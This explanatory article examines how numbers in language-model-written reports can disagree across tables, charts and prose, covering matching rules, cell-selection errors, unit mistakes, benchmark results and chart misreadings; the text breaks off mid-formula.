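# Keeping numbers consistent between charts, tables and text written by language models

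## What it means for text, tables and charts to agree

A language model is a program that has learned, from a large body of text, to continue a passage one short piece at a time. People now use these models to write sales summaries, research papers, briefings on public statistics and other documents full of numbers. These documents often give the same number in a table, a chart and a sentence, and the three versions should agree but often don't.

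A well-known example of the fault dates from 7 August 2025, when OpenAI presented GPT-5 in a livestream. One slide compared GPT-5 with two older OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o, on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix bugs in real software. As FlowingData pointed out, a bar labelled 52.8 was taller than a bar labelled 69.1, which was no taller than the one labelled 30.8. According to the description of the chart in timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), GPT-5 scored 52.8 per cent without its "thinking" mode and 74.9 with it, while o3 scored 69.1 and GPT-4o 30.8. A viewer who looked only at the bars would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5 beat o3 even with thinking switched off.

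Another slide gave GPT-5 a "coding deception" rate of 50.0 per cent and o3 a rate of 47.4 per cent, but o3's bar was roughly three times as tall, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*. OpenAI later corrected GPT-5's rate to 16.5 per cent, which fits the bar in the video. The error was therefore in the label, whereas the software slide had correct labels and wrong bars. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave much the same account in a comment quoted in Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch*.

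It is unknown whether a model drew the charts, and FlowingData noted that OpenAI did not say. Altman blamed tired staff and "human error", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*, but Tech.co doubted that an AI company would admit to anything else. The slides therefore don't show how often models make such mistakes. They are still a useful example because readers could see that a label and its bar disagreed but couldn't tell from the slide alone which to believe.

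### Models, source data and numeric claims

A language model produces numbers the same way it produces words, by generating a likely continuation of the preceding text. It doesn't look figures up unless a developer connects it to other software, and it may give a different figure even when the right one is in its input. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers altered a drug dosage in a model's input, and the model sometimes "corrected" it to another value.

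A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so it can read a chart from a picture or inspect one it has just made. A model usually makes a chart by writing a short program that plots the values. The program can also contain errors in the values the model types, the labels, or the scale of an axis.

The *source data* is the table or database that the prose and charts should describe. A *numeric claim* is a statement in prose, or a value plotted in a chart, that gives a quantity for a named thing at a named time. The thing and the time matter as much as the quantity. Solatorio stores each value in the source data with an identifier, an indicator (such as GDP growth), an entity (such as the Philippines), a time, a unit and notes such as the dataset version. Anyone checking a sentence has to find the same details in the prose, where some may be several sentences away or missing.

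A note on how a test was run can change what a score supports, as with GPT-5's 74.9 per cent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) states that the company ran the test on a fixed subset of 477 tasks. The full test has 500. PC Gamer reported that some observers wondered whether the 23 missing tasks explained GPT-5's narrow lead over Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which had scored 74.5. If GPT-5 had failed all 23, its score on the full test would have been about 71.5 per cent, and if it had solved them all, about 76. The 74.9 figure can therefore be accurate without proving the sentence "GPT-5 scores higher than Claude Opus 4.1 on this test".

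### Four kinds of claim in one small table

Consider an invented company with two sales regions.

| Revenue, million dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| North | 412.6 | 438.9 |
| South | 187.3 | 171.8 |
| Total | 599.9 | 610.7 |

A *quoted number* is a copy of one cell, perhaps rounded or in another unit. For example, a report might say that the North took in 438.9 million dollars in 2025, or 439 million, or 0.44 billion. Checking a quoted number means finding the cell and comparing the two values, and finding the cell is often the harder part. Suppose the report says "The South took in 187.3 million dollars in 2025", but 187.3 is in the column to the left of the 2025 figures. A checker that only searches the table for 187.3 will approve the sentence. Lin and Tang (2026), in *MM-ReportBench*, tested how well models write illustrated reports from tables, and found that the wrong values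 often looked plausible but had been swapped between columns or were ten times too large or small.

A *derived number* is the result of a calculation on several cells. The North's growth is (438.9 − 412.6) ÷ 412.6, or 6.4 per cent. The same calculation gives a fall of 8.3 per cent for the South and a rise of 1.8 per cent for the total. None of these percentages appears in the table, so a checker needs to know which cells and formula produced each one.

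A change in a share can be given in percentage points or as a percentage, and confusing the two makes the text disagree with the table. The South accounted for 31.2 per cent of revenue in 2024 (187.3 of 599.9) and 28.1 per cent in 2025 (171.8 of 610.7). Its share fell by 3.1 percentage points, which is 9.9 per cent of the starting share. "The South's share fell 3.1 per cent" would mean a drop from 31.2 to about 30.3 per cent, a much smaller fall than the table shows. A checker that compares only the digits would miss this error.

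Rounding too early also causes mismatches. A writer who rounds the North's revenue to 413 and 439 before dividing gets growth of 6.3 per cent, where the table gives 6.4. The South's error is larger, since 187 and 172 give a fall of 8.0 per cent instead of the true 8.3. The total happens to be unaffected, because 600 and 611 still give 1.8. In the North's case, 413 could stand for anything between 412.5 and 413.5, and 439 for anything between 438.5 and 439.5, so the actual growth could be anywhere from 6.0 to 6.5 per cent. Calculating from the unrounded cells and rounding once, at the end, avoids the problem.

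That remedy can make correct figures look inconsistent. The sentence "Revenue in the North rose from 413 to 439 million dollars, or 6.4 per cent" is correct, but a reader who calculates the growth from those two revenue figures will get 6.3 per cent. A checker that does the same calculation will raise a *false alarm*, marking a correct number as wrong.

A *comparison* asserts an order, sometimes without any number, as in "The North is the larger region". Comparisons are common. In *From Prose to Properties*, He, Liu and Chen (2026) sorted 136 claims from 23 research papers while designing software to test them, and classed 29 as comparisons, nearly as many as the 31 that gave a value, ratio or mean to check against a number. A tool that looks only for digits would miss many comparisons.

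Whether a comparison is correct depends on what it covers. In one paper that He and colleagues examined, one measure predicts the accuracy of image classifiers better than its rival on four named datasets. The order reverses on a fifth, but the paper's claim expressly excludes that dataset, so a checker that tested every row of the table would wrongly call the claim false. Comparisons also depend on precision. He and colleagues leave a comparison undecided when the gap between two numbers is smaller than half a unit in the last printed place of the coarser one. If a rival company reports revenue of 413 million dollars and the North reports 412.6 million, the gap is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, so readers can't tell from the printed figures which is larger.

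A *description of trend* expresses a change in words, such as the South "slumped" or total revenue "edged up". Software can easily check the direction, but it can check the strength only if someone has defined the words in advance, for instance by deciding that "flat" covers any change under 2 per cent. Total revenue was flat in 2025 by that definition, but would count as growing if the threshold were 1 per cent. Two years of data cannot support the word "steadily". The claim that "the North drove the company's growth" combines arithmetic with explanation. The North added 26.3 million dollars and the company as a whole added 10.8 million, so the North accounted for all the net growth, but the table doesn't show why.

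### When a number counts as a match

A *matching rule* is the stated test of whether a number in the output agrees with the source. Solatorio, whose protocol marks a number as verified only after software has checked it, gives four such rules as formulas. Here, $\hat v$ is the displayed number, converted into the source's unit, and $v^*$ is the source value.

- Exact equality: $\hat v = v^*$.
- Rounding to $d$ decimal places: $\mathrm{round}_d(\hat v) = \mathrm{round}_d(v^*)$.
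- Equivalent unit: $\hat v \cdot s = v^*$ for some factor $s$ in an approved set, such as 1,000 for "thousand".
- Tolerance: $|\hat v - v^*| \le \max(\delta,\ \rho\,|v^*|)$, provided that the text also contains a word such as "about". Here $\delta$ is a fixed margin and $\rho$ a proportion of the source value.

Requiring exact equality is far too strict for most prose, though Solatorio suggests it for drug dosages. In Solatorio's demonstration, a model looks up the Philippine economy's 2024 growth in a World Bank database and gets 5.69201612823412. It reasonably rounds this to 5.69 per cent, but the exact rule flags the number.

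The looser rules need to be specified exactly, because the same two numbers can agree under one rule and disagree under another. Suppose the source value is 5.7 and the text gives "about 6.0", a difference of 0.3. A tolerance of 10 per cent allows a difference of up to 0.57, so 6.0 passes, but a tolerance of 1 per cent allows only 0.057, so it fails. Similarly, 6.0 is accepted if the rule is to round to whole numbers, but rejected if the rule is to round to one decimal place.

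Now try 6.4 in place of 6.0. No reader would accept 6.4 as a rounded form of 5.7, but the formula does. It rounds both sides, 6.4 becomes 6, 5.7 becomes 6, and the two match. Rounding to whole numbers in this way admits everything from 5.5 up to just under 6.5, which at the upper end is laxer than the 10 per cent tolerance. The repair is to round the source value only and to require that the displayed number equal the result:

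$$\hat v = \mathrm{round}_d(v^*)$$

Under this rule, a displayed 6 matches 5.7, but a displayed 6.4 does not. Solatorio's worked example in fact follows the repaired version, since it rounds 5.7 to 6 and does not change the displayed number.

| Rule, with a source value of 5.7 | 6.0 on display | 6.4 on display |
|---|---|---|
| Exact equality | fails | fails |
| Rounding both sides to one decimal | fails | fails |
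| Rounding both sides to whole numbers | passes | passes |
| Rounding only the source to a whole number | passes | fails |
| "About", within 10 per cent | passes | fails |
| "About", within 1 per cent | fails | fails |

Taking $d$ from the number of decimals shown is better still. A printed 6 has none, so it matches 5.7. A printed 6.0 is the same quantity, but it implies accuracy to one decimal place, so it should not match 5.7.

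The unit rule has gaps of a similar sort. It asks only that some approved factor work, so "0.4389 million dollars" would pass for the North's 438.9 million if the set contained 1,000. The factor has to be the one that the sentence actually states. Taken alone, the rule is also too strict for ordinary rounding: 0.44 billion dollars is a fair way to give the North's revenue, but 0.44 × 1,000 is 440 and not 438.9. Combining the two rules solves this. If $n$ is the number as printed and $s$ the factor that the sentence names, the test becomes

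$$n = \mathrm{round}_d(v^*/s)$$

and 438.9 ÷ 1,000, to two decimals, is indeed 0.44.

He and colleagues apply the repaired rounding rule in reverse to find which true values could lie behind a printed number. A printed 8.4, for example, could stand for anything from 8.35 to 8.45. This test exposed a mistake in a published paper on APT, a method for shrinking language models while training them. The paper's text reports that APT trains a model called RoBERTa 8.4 times faster than an alternative does, but the training times in its table, 5,128.3 and 592.1, have a ratio of 8.66. Its authors confirmed the error.

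The printed 8.4 is about 3 per cent below the ratio in the table, so a 5 per cent tolerance would have accepted it. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses a 5 per cent margin to decide whether a model has reproduced a published result. That margin is reasonable when somebody has rerun a whole analysis from raw records, but a writer who has the table has much less excuse for an error of that size. For copied figures and simple calculations, the repaired rounding rule is the better default, with tolerances kept for figures explicitly given as approximate.

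Even a fixed margin can accept errors near zero. If growth was 0.3 per cent and the margin $\delta$ is 0.5 percentage points, the rule accepts "about −0.2 per cent", which reports a decline instead of growth. A separate check of the sign would catch this and takes almost no extra work.

### Consistency and faithfulness

*Faithfulness* means that a statement or chart agrees with the source data. *Cross-modal consistency* means that a document's prose, tables and charts agree with one another. A document can be consistent without being faithful, for example when its prose, tables and charts all give the same wrong number.

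Suppose a model swaps the South's two values when it loads the example table. Its chart shows revenue in the South rising from 171.8 to 187.3 million dollars, and it writes, "Revenue in the South grew by 9.0 per cent in 2025." The percentage is correct for the charted values, so the sentence matches the chart, but both are wrong because the South's revenue fell by 8.3 per cent. Comparing the sentence with the chart cannot reveal the error. If the document also prints the correct totals, a careful reader can detect it, because 438.9 and 187.3 add up to 626.2, not the stated 610.7. Without the totals, the error cannot be detected from the document alone.

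A contradiction is more informative than agreement. When a chart and a sentence give incompatible values for the same thing at the same time, at least one of them must differ from the source, and a reader can know this without seeing the data. Readers could detect the errors in the GPT-5 slides this way. Deciding which side to correct still requires the data. OpenAI had to redraw bars on one slide and change a number on the other.

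Deciding whether two figures are "incompatible" also requires a matching rule. Prose that gives 6.4 per cent beside a chart label of 6 per cent is fine, because both are roundings of one value. But a generous tolerance can allow figures that look inconsistent. Within 5 per cent, "about 400 million" and "about 425 million" are both acceptable for the North's 412.6 million. A document that used one on page 2 and the other on page 9 would satisfy the rule but look careless to anyone who read both pages.

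Evaluators do not always distinguish the two properties. *EvidFuse* (2026), a paper on generating reports with charts, includes instructions for a *model judge*, a language model that grades another's output, to rank reports by text-chart consistency. The judge should favour reports that use the same names, units and thresholds throughout, and that tie each major conclusion to a chart or table with the same time range, variables and comparison groups. These are good criteria for consistency, and they catch mistakes that comparing digits would miss, such as a sentence about 2025 that refers to a chart of 2024. But a report with the South's columns swapped could still satisfy them all.

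Lin and Tang score the properties separately. They check whether the trend, values and labels in the prose match the chart. In other parts of the evaluation, they check the numbers in the prose and the points in the chart against the source tables. One failure they describe is a line chart that shows growth of 20 per cent where the table gives 5. A sentence repeating the 20 per cent would match that chart, so only the comparison with the table would show that both are wrong.

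A chart can mislead even when its values are correct. If a chart shows the North's revenue as two bars on an axis that starts at 400 million dollars instead of zero, the height of the 2024 bar represents 12.6 million and the height of the 2025 bar represents 38.9 million. The second bar is about three times as tall as the first, although revenue grew by only 6.4 per cent. Every label is correct and each bar ends at the right point on the axis. The sentence "revenue tripled" would match the relative heights of the bars but contradict the values on the axis. Lin and Tang's evaluation checks for a zero baseline as part of a score for technical correctness, which they keep separate from the accuracy of the plotted data.

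Solatorio points out that even a faithful number may be wrong, because verification only checks that it matches a chosen source, which may itself contain errors. The source may also change. If the invented company's accountants later revise the South's revenue for 2024, a report that was faithful to the old table will be unfaithful to the new one, and readers will need a note of the dataset's version to know which table the report describes.

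## Writing prose from a table

To write "Revenue in the South fell by 8.3 per cent to 171.8 million dollars in 2025", a model has to find two cells in the example table, calculate a percentage from them, attach the right region, year and unit, and choose the verb "fell". A mistake in any of these steps makes the sentence unfaithful to the table, but it usually still reads as smoothly as a correct one.

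Finding the right cells is hard because neighbouring cells hold plausible values, such as the South's 187.3 for 2024 or the North's 438.9 for 2025. In *TABVERSE* (2026), a test of how well models read tables in different formats, models sometimes picked the wrong occurrence of a repeated value or compared values within the wrong set of rows. The researchers observed these errors in outputs from several models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

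A model can use the right cells and still calculate the wrong percentage. The South's revenue fell by 15.5 million dollars, which is 8.3 per cent of the 2024 figure. A model that divides by the 2025 figure instead will wrongly report a fall of 9.0 per cent.

Units often appear apart from their values. In the example table, "million dollars" appears only in the heading, so a model that copies 171.8 must also copy the unit from there. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested models on company annual reports in *FAITH* and found them writing "$150" for "$150 million". *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that models working in Japanese often wrote "760 million yen" for 7.6 billion. Japanese has a word for 100 million but no single word for a billion, which makes that conversion easy to get wrong.

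A wrong verb can reverse the meaning of a sentence whose numbers are all correct. In *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2024) gave models the results of a Minnesota referendum in which 53.84 per cent voted no. T5, an older Google model, wrote that voters had "approved" the amendment by 53.84 per cent. It also reported the 46.16 per cent who voted yes as the turnout.

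### A table as a string of text

A person sees at a glance that 171.8 is below "2025" and beside "South". A language model receives the table as a single string of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that it reads and writes. In one common format, with commas between cells and a line break (shown here as a slash) after each row, the example table becomes:

`Revenue (million dollars),2024,2025 / North,412.6,438.9 / South,187.3,171.8 / Total,599.9,610.7`

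To connect 171.8 with 2025, the model has to identify both as the third item in their rows. This is easy with three short rows, but in a long table, thousands of tokens may separate a value from its heading, with many similar numbers in between. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) tested models on two-column chart data that averaged 3,742 tokens per table.

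Length alone is associated with more errors. *RUST-BENCH* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B on tables of 10,000 to 85,000 tokens. All three became steadily less accurate as the tables grew, and the decline became steeper somewhere between 35,000 and 50,000 tokens. Software that splits documents into pieces before passing them to a model also causes errors. *LIT-RAGBench* split tables longer than 512 tokens, and nearly all models failed to extract the relevant data. A piece that contains the South's row without the heading row doesn't show which revenue belongs to which year.

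Some systems repeat the column heading beside every value. Sundararajan and colleagues used tables in this form and still found errors that they could trace to the input. Their tables came from ToTTo, a collection that pairs Wikipedia tables with one-sentence descriptions. In one table, Eleanor Holmes Norton won an election with 90 per cent of the vote, but the cells passed to the model left out her percentage. Meta's Llama 2 13B gave Norton the losing candidate's 7.54 per cent and invented 22.38 per cent for the loser. When the researchers supplied the missing cells, the model got both percentages right.

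Cells that held several values also caused errors. One cell listed four Senate candidates from Alaska with their parties and percentages, and T5 wrote that the winner had beaten the runner-up by "45.8% to 3.7%", which are the shares of the second and third candidates. Sundararajan and colleagues repaired such inputs by hand, mainly by putting one value in each cell and adding missing cells. Factual errors fell by 57 to 62 per cent in two sizes of T5 and by 52 to 76 per cent in two sizes of Llama 2. The researchers chose mostly inputs that had caused errors, so an average table would benefit less, and newer models may cope better with untidy cells. Even so, tidying a table takes much less effort than checking every sentence written from it.

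### How often models misread a table

Language models can make careless errors even when a table is tidy. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted *data referencing errors*, which they divide into two types. An *incorrect citation* is a wrong value, a value from the wrong row or column, or an invented one. *Omitted information* means leaving out values that the task requires, such as one row when the model is supposed to list them all. They don't count a wrong calculation from the right values as a data referencing error.

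The judge was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which received the table and the correct answer to each question. The correct answer was included because the judge accepted wrong responses too easily without it. In one medal table, the Soviet Union's seven gold medals appeared as "\*7\*", and a model mistook this for the number of silver medals. Sonnet approved the response when it had only the table. When it also had the correct answer, it found that the Soviet Union had won three silver medals. Three annotators reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts and rated 92.67 per cent of them correct on average.

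The following results are for WTQ, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables. The error rate is the percentage of responses with at least one data referencing error.

| Model | Correct answers (%) | Error rate (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.38 | 5.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.14 | 14.04 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.69 | 16.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.32 | 17.56 |
| Table-R1-Zero-7B | 76.10 | 19.29 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.76 | 35.52 |
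| Distill-Llama-8B | 59.78 | 37.96 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.47 | 46.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55.71 | 46.48 |

Small differences in the last column mean little, because the judge was wrong about 7 per cent of the time, which is more than the whole error rate of gpt-oss-20b. The judge's mistakes are less likely to explain the large differences. Table-R1-Zero-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained further on table questions. The extra training raised accuracy from 43 to 76 per cent but didn't lower the error rate. Evidently, training a model to reach the right answer doesn't teach it to cite the table correctly along the way.

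The error rate also varied with the type of table. Qwen3-8B's rate was 10.55 per cent on TableBench, a mixed set of table questions, 14.06 per cent on claims about scientific tables, and 33.57 per cent on FinQA, which uses financial reports. The rate was 18.45 per cent when the model wrote descriptions of ToTTo tables, the task closest to report writing. Changing the format of the WTQ tables had less effect, with rates between 14.04 and 17.54 per cent.

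Telling the model to be careful helped only slightly. With an added instruction not to omit, miscite or fabricate anything, Qwen3-8B's rate on WTQ fell from 14.04 to 12.50 per cent. Asking it to check its own work can also fail. Given a table of 20 cycling results and asked to count the first places, Qwen3-8B listed 19 rows and counted 16 wins instead of 17. It rechecked several times and tried numbering the rows from zero, but each new list left out the same row. Yang and colleagues conclude that after a first error the model relies more on the text it has already written than on the table. For a long report, this suggests that a fresh check against the table is more useful than asking the model to review its draft in the same conversation.

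A correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct citations. On WTQ, 46.89 per cent of Qwen3-8B's responses with a data referencing error still reached the right answer. Combined with the model's accuracy, this gives the share of correct answers that contained an error:

$$\frac{14.04\% \times 46.89\%}{77.14\%} \approx 8.5\%$$

The same calculation for FinQA gives about 30 per cent. In one response about a scientific table, the model misquoted 0.714 as 0.704 but correctly concluded that a rival score of 0.763 was higher. A test that checks only the conclusion would accept this response, even though a published report that used it would contain a wrong number.

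### Catching the errors during writing

Yang and colleagues tried two ways of using the judge to improve the output. In *filtering*, the model answers each question eight times and the judge keeps the responses with the fewest data referencing errors. On WTQ questions where only some of the eight responses contained such an error, filtering raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 64.59 to 70.44 per cent. Taking the most common of the eight answers did as well without a judge, at 70.84 per cent. Combining filtering with this vote gave 73.49 per cent.

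In *resampling*, the judge checks a response piece by piece, and the model rewrites any piece that fails, up to eight attempts. Accuracy improved most for Distill-Qwen-7B on TableBench, rising from 54.77 to 66.73 per cent. Qwen3-8B on FinQA gained only 0.43 points. A second attempt often succeeds, which shows that many of these errors are slips rather than the result of a lack of ability.

All these gains depended on a judge that had the correct answers, which nobody has when writing a new report. So the researchers trained a small *critic*, a model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to find errors using only the table. They first trained it to imitate Sonnet's verdicts, then rewarded it for agreeing with them. Training raised its F1 score, which combines the share of errors it catches with the share of its reported errors that are real, from 69.51 to 78.16 per cent. They trained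 another version on errors they had inserted themselves, for example by swapping rows. It did worse than the untrained model on financial tables, so artificial errors may be a poor substitute for real ones.

Resampling with the critic reduced Qwen3-8B's error rate on WTQ from 14.04 to 10.08 per cent, and Distill-Qwen-7B's from 46.04 to 30.59. On FinQA, Qwen3-8B's rate fell only from 33.57 to 31.21, so more than nine-tenths of the faulty responses remained. A small critic takes little enough compute to run on every draft, but it is far from sufficient for financial tables.

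### Evidence on stronger models

The models in this study had 1.7 to 20 billion parameters, counting only the 17 billion that Llama 4 Scout uses at a time, so the error rates can't be applied to the leading models of 2026. Older figures are even less applicable. Song and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that 76 to 86 per cent of the texts that several 7-billion-parameter models wrote from data contained at least one error.

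The most recent evidence on leading models comes from database queries. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026) tested models on turning questions about public statistics into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Claude 5 left out a necessary dimension, such as region or year, in 19.0 per cent of its queries, and GPT 6 did so in 17.7 per cent. In the example table, leaving out the region would return the company's 610.7 million dollars instead of the South's 171.8 million. The models already had the correct tables, so their main difficulty was choosing the right cells. A model writing prose from a small table doesn't have to know a statistical office's category codes, but the result shows that even the strongest models still have trouble with this first step.

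Other 2026 tests of strong models give somewhat better results. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), Claude Opus with reasoning switched on retrieved the right financial value for 94.6 per cent of questions about cash flow and 86.9 per cent of those about operating measures. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), 1.7 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's claims and 2.3 per cent of GPT-5.2's lacked support in the source documents, compared with a human baseline of about 2.8 per cent. That test covered financial texts generally, not tables specifically. These results suggest that strong models seldom invent figures but still quite often select the wrong ones.

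### Quoted and derived numbers in annual reports

In a 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models do worse on derived numbers than on quoted ones. They took sentences from the management discussion in the annual reports of 453 large American companies and hid one number in each test item. The model had to restore it from the report's tables and some surrounding text. They sorted the numbers into direct lookups, comparisons of one quantity across periods or categories, calculations with two quantities, and calculations with three or more. The strongest models they tested also date from 2025.

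| Accuracy (%) | Lookup (1,606) | Comparison (635) | Two quantities (135) | Three or more (10) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.0 | 82.6 | 94.1 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 94.0 | 96.3 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 77.8 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.7 | 40.9 | 53.3 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.1 | 35.7 | 54.1 | 0.0 |

The near-zero scores in the last column are from open models, and the two best commercial models scored 80 and 90 per cent. Each score in that column is based on only 10 numbers, so one answer changes it by 10 points. A smaller set with labels from human experts contained 8 more such calculations. Across both sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 15 of 18, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 11, GPT-4.1 solved 6 and Llama 3.3 70B solved 1. The order of the models is plausible, but the exact percentages are not worth quoting.

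The other columns don't show a steady decline from quoted to derived numbers. Llama 3.3 70B did better on calculations with two quantities than on lookups. The labelling may be one reason. In the large set, each number's type was the majority label from the models that restored it correctly, and numbers that no model restored were left unlabelled. In the set with expert labels, all five models in the table did better on lookups than on comparisons. Llama 3.3 70B scored 66.0 per cent on lookups and 36.2 per cent on comparisons.

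Two features of the test inflate the scores somewhat. The researchers kept a number only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged that it could be worked out, and these three were also among the models tested. The matching rule rounds both numbers to the precision of the less precise one, so an answer of $400 million would count as correct when the actual figure is $438.9 million.

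Many of the failures were errors of scale. Zhang and colleagues calculate that correcting these alone would raise Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 37.0 to 57.7 per cent. In their text they mislabel the 37.0 as "value accuracy", but in their table it is the overall accuracy and the value accuracy is 40.9.

In a harder case, a fund had bought 90 per cent of a venture that owned a shopping centre, and the hidden number was the price of that stake, 20.2 million dollars. The centre had cost 62.1 million, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90 per cent of that without subtracting the mortgage, getting 55.9 million. Gemini 2.5 Pro found a table entry that put an 18.1 per cent share of the debt at 7.2 million and inferred a total debt of 39.7 million. It subtracted this from 62.1 million and took 90 per cent of the remainder to reach 20.2 million. It matched the last digit by luck, because 7.2 divided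 by 0.181 is 39.78, and carrying that through without rounding gives 20.1 million.

### Training on texts that go beyond their tables

Some invented figures come from training. To teach a model to describe data, developers often pair existing tables with existing texts, and the texts contain facts missing from the tables. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, call this *source-reference divergence* and identify it as the main way training data cause ungrounded writing. In one of their examples, a model describing a basketball game from a table of wins, losses and points writes that Houston has won "six of their last seven" games, which can't be worked out from the table. Sports reports often contain such sentences, so a model trained on them learns to write them whether or not it has the data. Similarly, a model trained on company reports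 might write that the South's revenue fell "because of weak demand".

If imitating human texts encourages unsupported statements, a model could sound more like a human writer while becoming less faithful to the table. Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, observed this pattern in LLaDA, a *diffusion* language model. Most language models write from left to right, but LLaDA starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds. The researchers scored its descriptions of ToTTo tables with BLEU, which measures overlap with the wording of a human description, and with an entailment score, which is a second model's estimate of whether the table supports the sentence. With no examples in its instructions, LLaDA scored 11.3 on BLEU and 0.78 on entailment. With five examples, BLEU rose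 to 22.0 but entailment fell to 0.52.

Further training on 5,000 ToTTo examples produced the study's highest BLEU score, 24.15, but an entailment score of only 0.36. When the researchers read 30 outputs from each version, they judged 47 per cent of the original model's descriptions faithful and 27 per cent of the trained model's. The trained model more often replaced one name or item with another. Thirty outputs are few, and the only left-to-right models tested were GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which are small and old, so the study can't show whether diffusion models are more faithful than current left-to-right models. The results are still a good reason not to judge prose about a table by its similarity to a human-written version.

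In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) studied *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on specialised material. They had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model summarise 240 financial texts. Half the texts contained no sums of money, so any sum in their summaries was invented. The original model invented one in 0.8 per cent of these summaries. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of financial writing, it did so in 96.7 per cent. A version trained on further examples of financial questions and arithmetic did so in 90.0 per cent.

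The fine-tuned models had apparently memorised stock phrases. The version trained on arithmetic put "USD 1011 million" in half of its summaries, whatever the text was about. Arithmetic training improved calculation but did not stop the model from inventing figures. On a set of 50 problems, a model trained only on arithmetic went from 0 to 32 per cent of answers within 1 per cent of the right value.

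Across all 240 texts, Li and Liu report invented sums in 5.4 per cent of summaries by the original model, 82.5 per cent after training on financial writing and 90.8 per cent after the additional training. (The abstract gives the last figure as 98 per cent, which contradicts the paper's tables.) To check whether the amount of training explained the increase, they trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone, as many as the version trained on arithmetic had received in total. Its rate was lower, at 64.6 per cent, but it often repeated one sentence many times, which left less room for invented figures. On real company reports, the detector also wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the original model's summaries for sums that did come from the source.

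The study covers only one small model from 2023, and it tested summaries of text, not tables, so it doesn't prove that finance-tuned models in general are unreliable. But anyone choosing such a model for its professional style should first give it some inputs without numbers and check whether it adds any.

### When a value looks wrong to the model

A model's prior estimate of a value can also affect whether it uses the number in a document. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) altered numbers in documents and asked six models questions about them. The further a number was from the answer a model gave without the document, the less likely the model was to use it. For example, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of a drug as 20 milligrams when it had no document. It used the original document's figure of 30 and an altered figure of 45, but answered 20 again when the figure was changed to 3,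 12 or 300.

Rejecting 300 milligrams is sensible if the document may be wrong, but in a report the table is the standard. If a value looks wrong, the model should copy it and flag it, because silently replacing it could hide a typing error or a real but unusual value. Unusual values are often the reason for writing the report. If the South's revenue had fallen by 80 per cent, that would be the most important figure to check in the text.

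How much this matters for current models depends on the task. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) built two versions of a football database, one with real facts and one with altered facts such as players' birth dates and clubs' countries, and asked 214 matching questions about each. GPT-5.4-Mini correctly answered every question that required only a single row in both versions. On questions that linked several tables, its accuracy was 10.1 points lower with the altered facts. On questions that also required steps such as sorting or counting, its accuracy fell from 77.0 to 58.1 per cent, or 14 fewer correct answers out of 74. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell by 5.4 points on the same questions.

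Wang and Liu read the models' explanations and found that many used real-world facts instead of the table. They haven't yet checked systematically whether the wrong answers match the original database, so some of the loss may have other causes. They also asked for short answers without step-by-step reasoning, which probably made the longer questions harder.

Simply putting facts into sentences seems much safer. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine open models write text from short lists of true, false or fictional facts. On a scale from 1 to 5, faithfulness was only 0.05 points lower for false facts than for true ones. The difference was 0.18 when a less reliable model judged the texts, so part of the effect reported elsewhere may come from the judges. There were striking exceptions, such as when the data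 dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 and Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the real year.

The facts came from Czech and Slovak local knowledge, so the models may have learned little that conflicted with the inputs. That can't fully explain the result, because the larger models still scored 4.92 on inputs they had themselves classified as false. The task probably matters more, because the models only had to put each fact into words, as in Wang and Liu's single-row questions, where strong models also made almost no extra errors. Kochelka and colleagues also tried telling the models to treat the data as authoritative and not to correct anything, but the average score got slightly worse, by 0.012 points.

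## Describing a chart from its image

A table gives its numbers as text, but a chart shows them as heights, lengths or positions, so a model describing a chart from its image has to measure them first. Suppose the example table is redrawn as a bar chart, with blue bars for the North and orange bars for the South, and a vision-language model has to state the North's revenue in 2025. It must use the legend to see that blue stands for the North, find the blue bar above "2025", compare the top of that bar with the vertical axis, and estimate where it falls between two marks.

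If the nearest marks are 400 and 450, the reading is

$$\text{value} = 400 + 50 \times p$$

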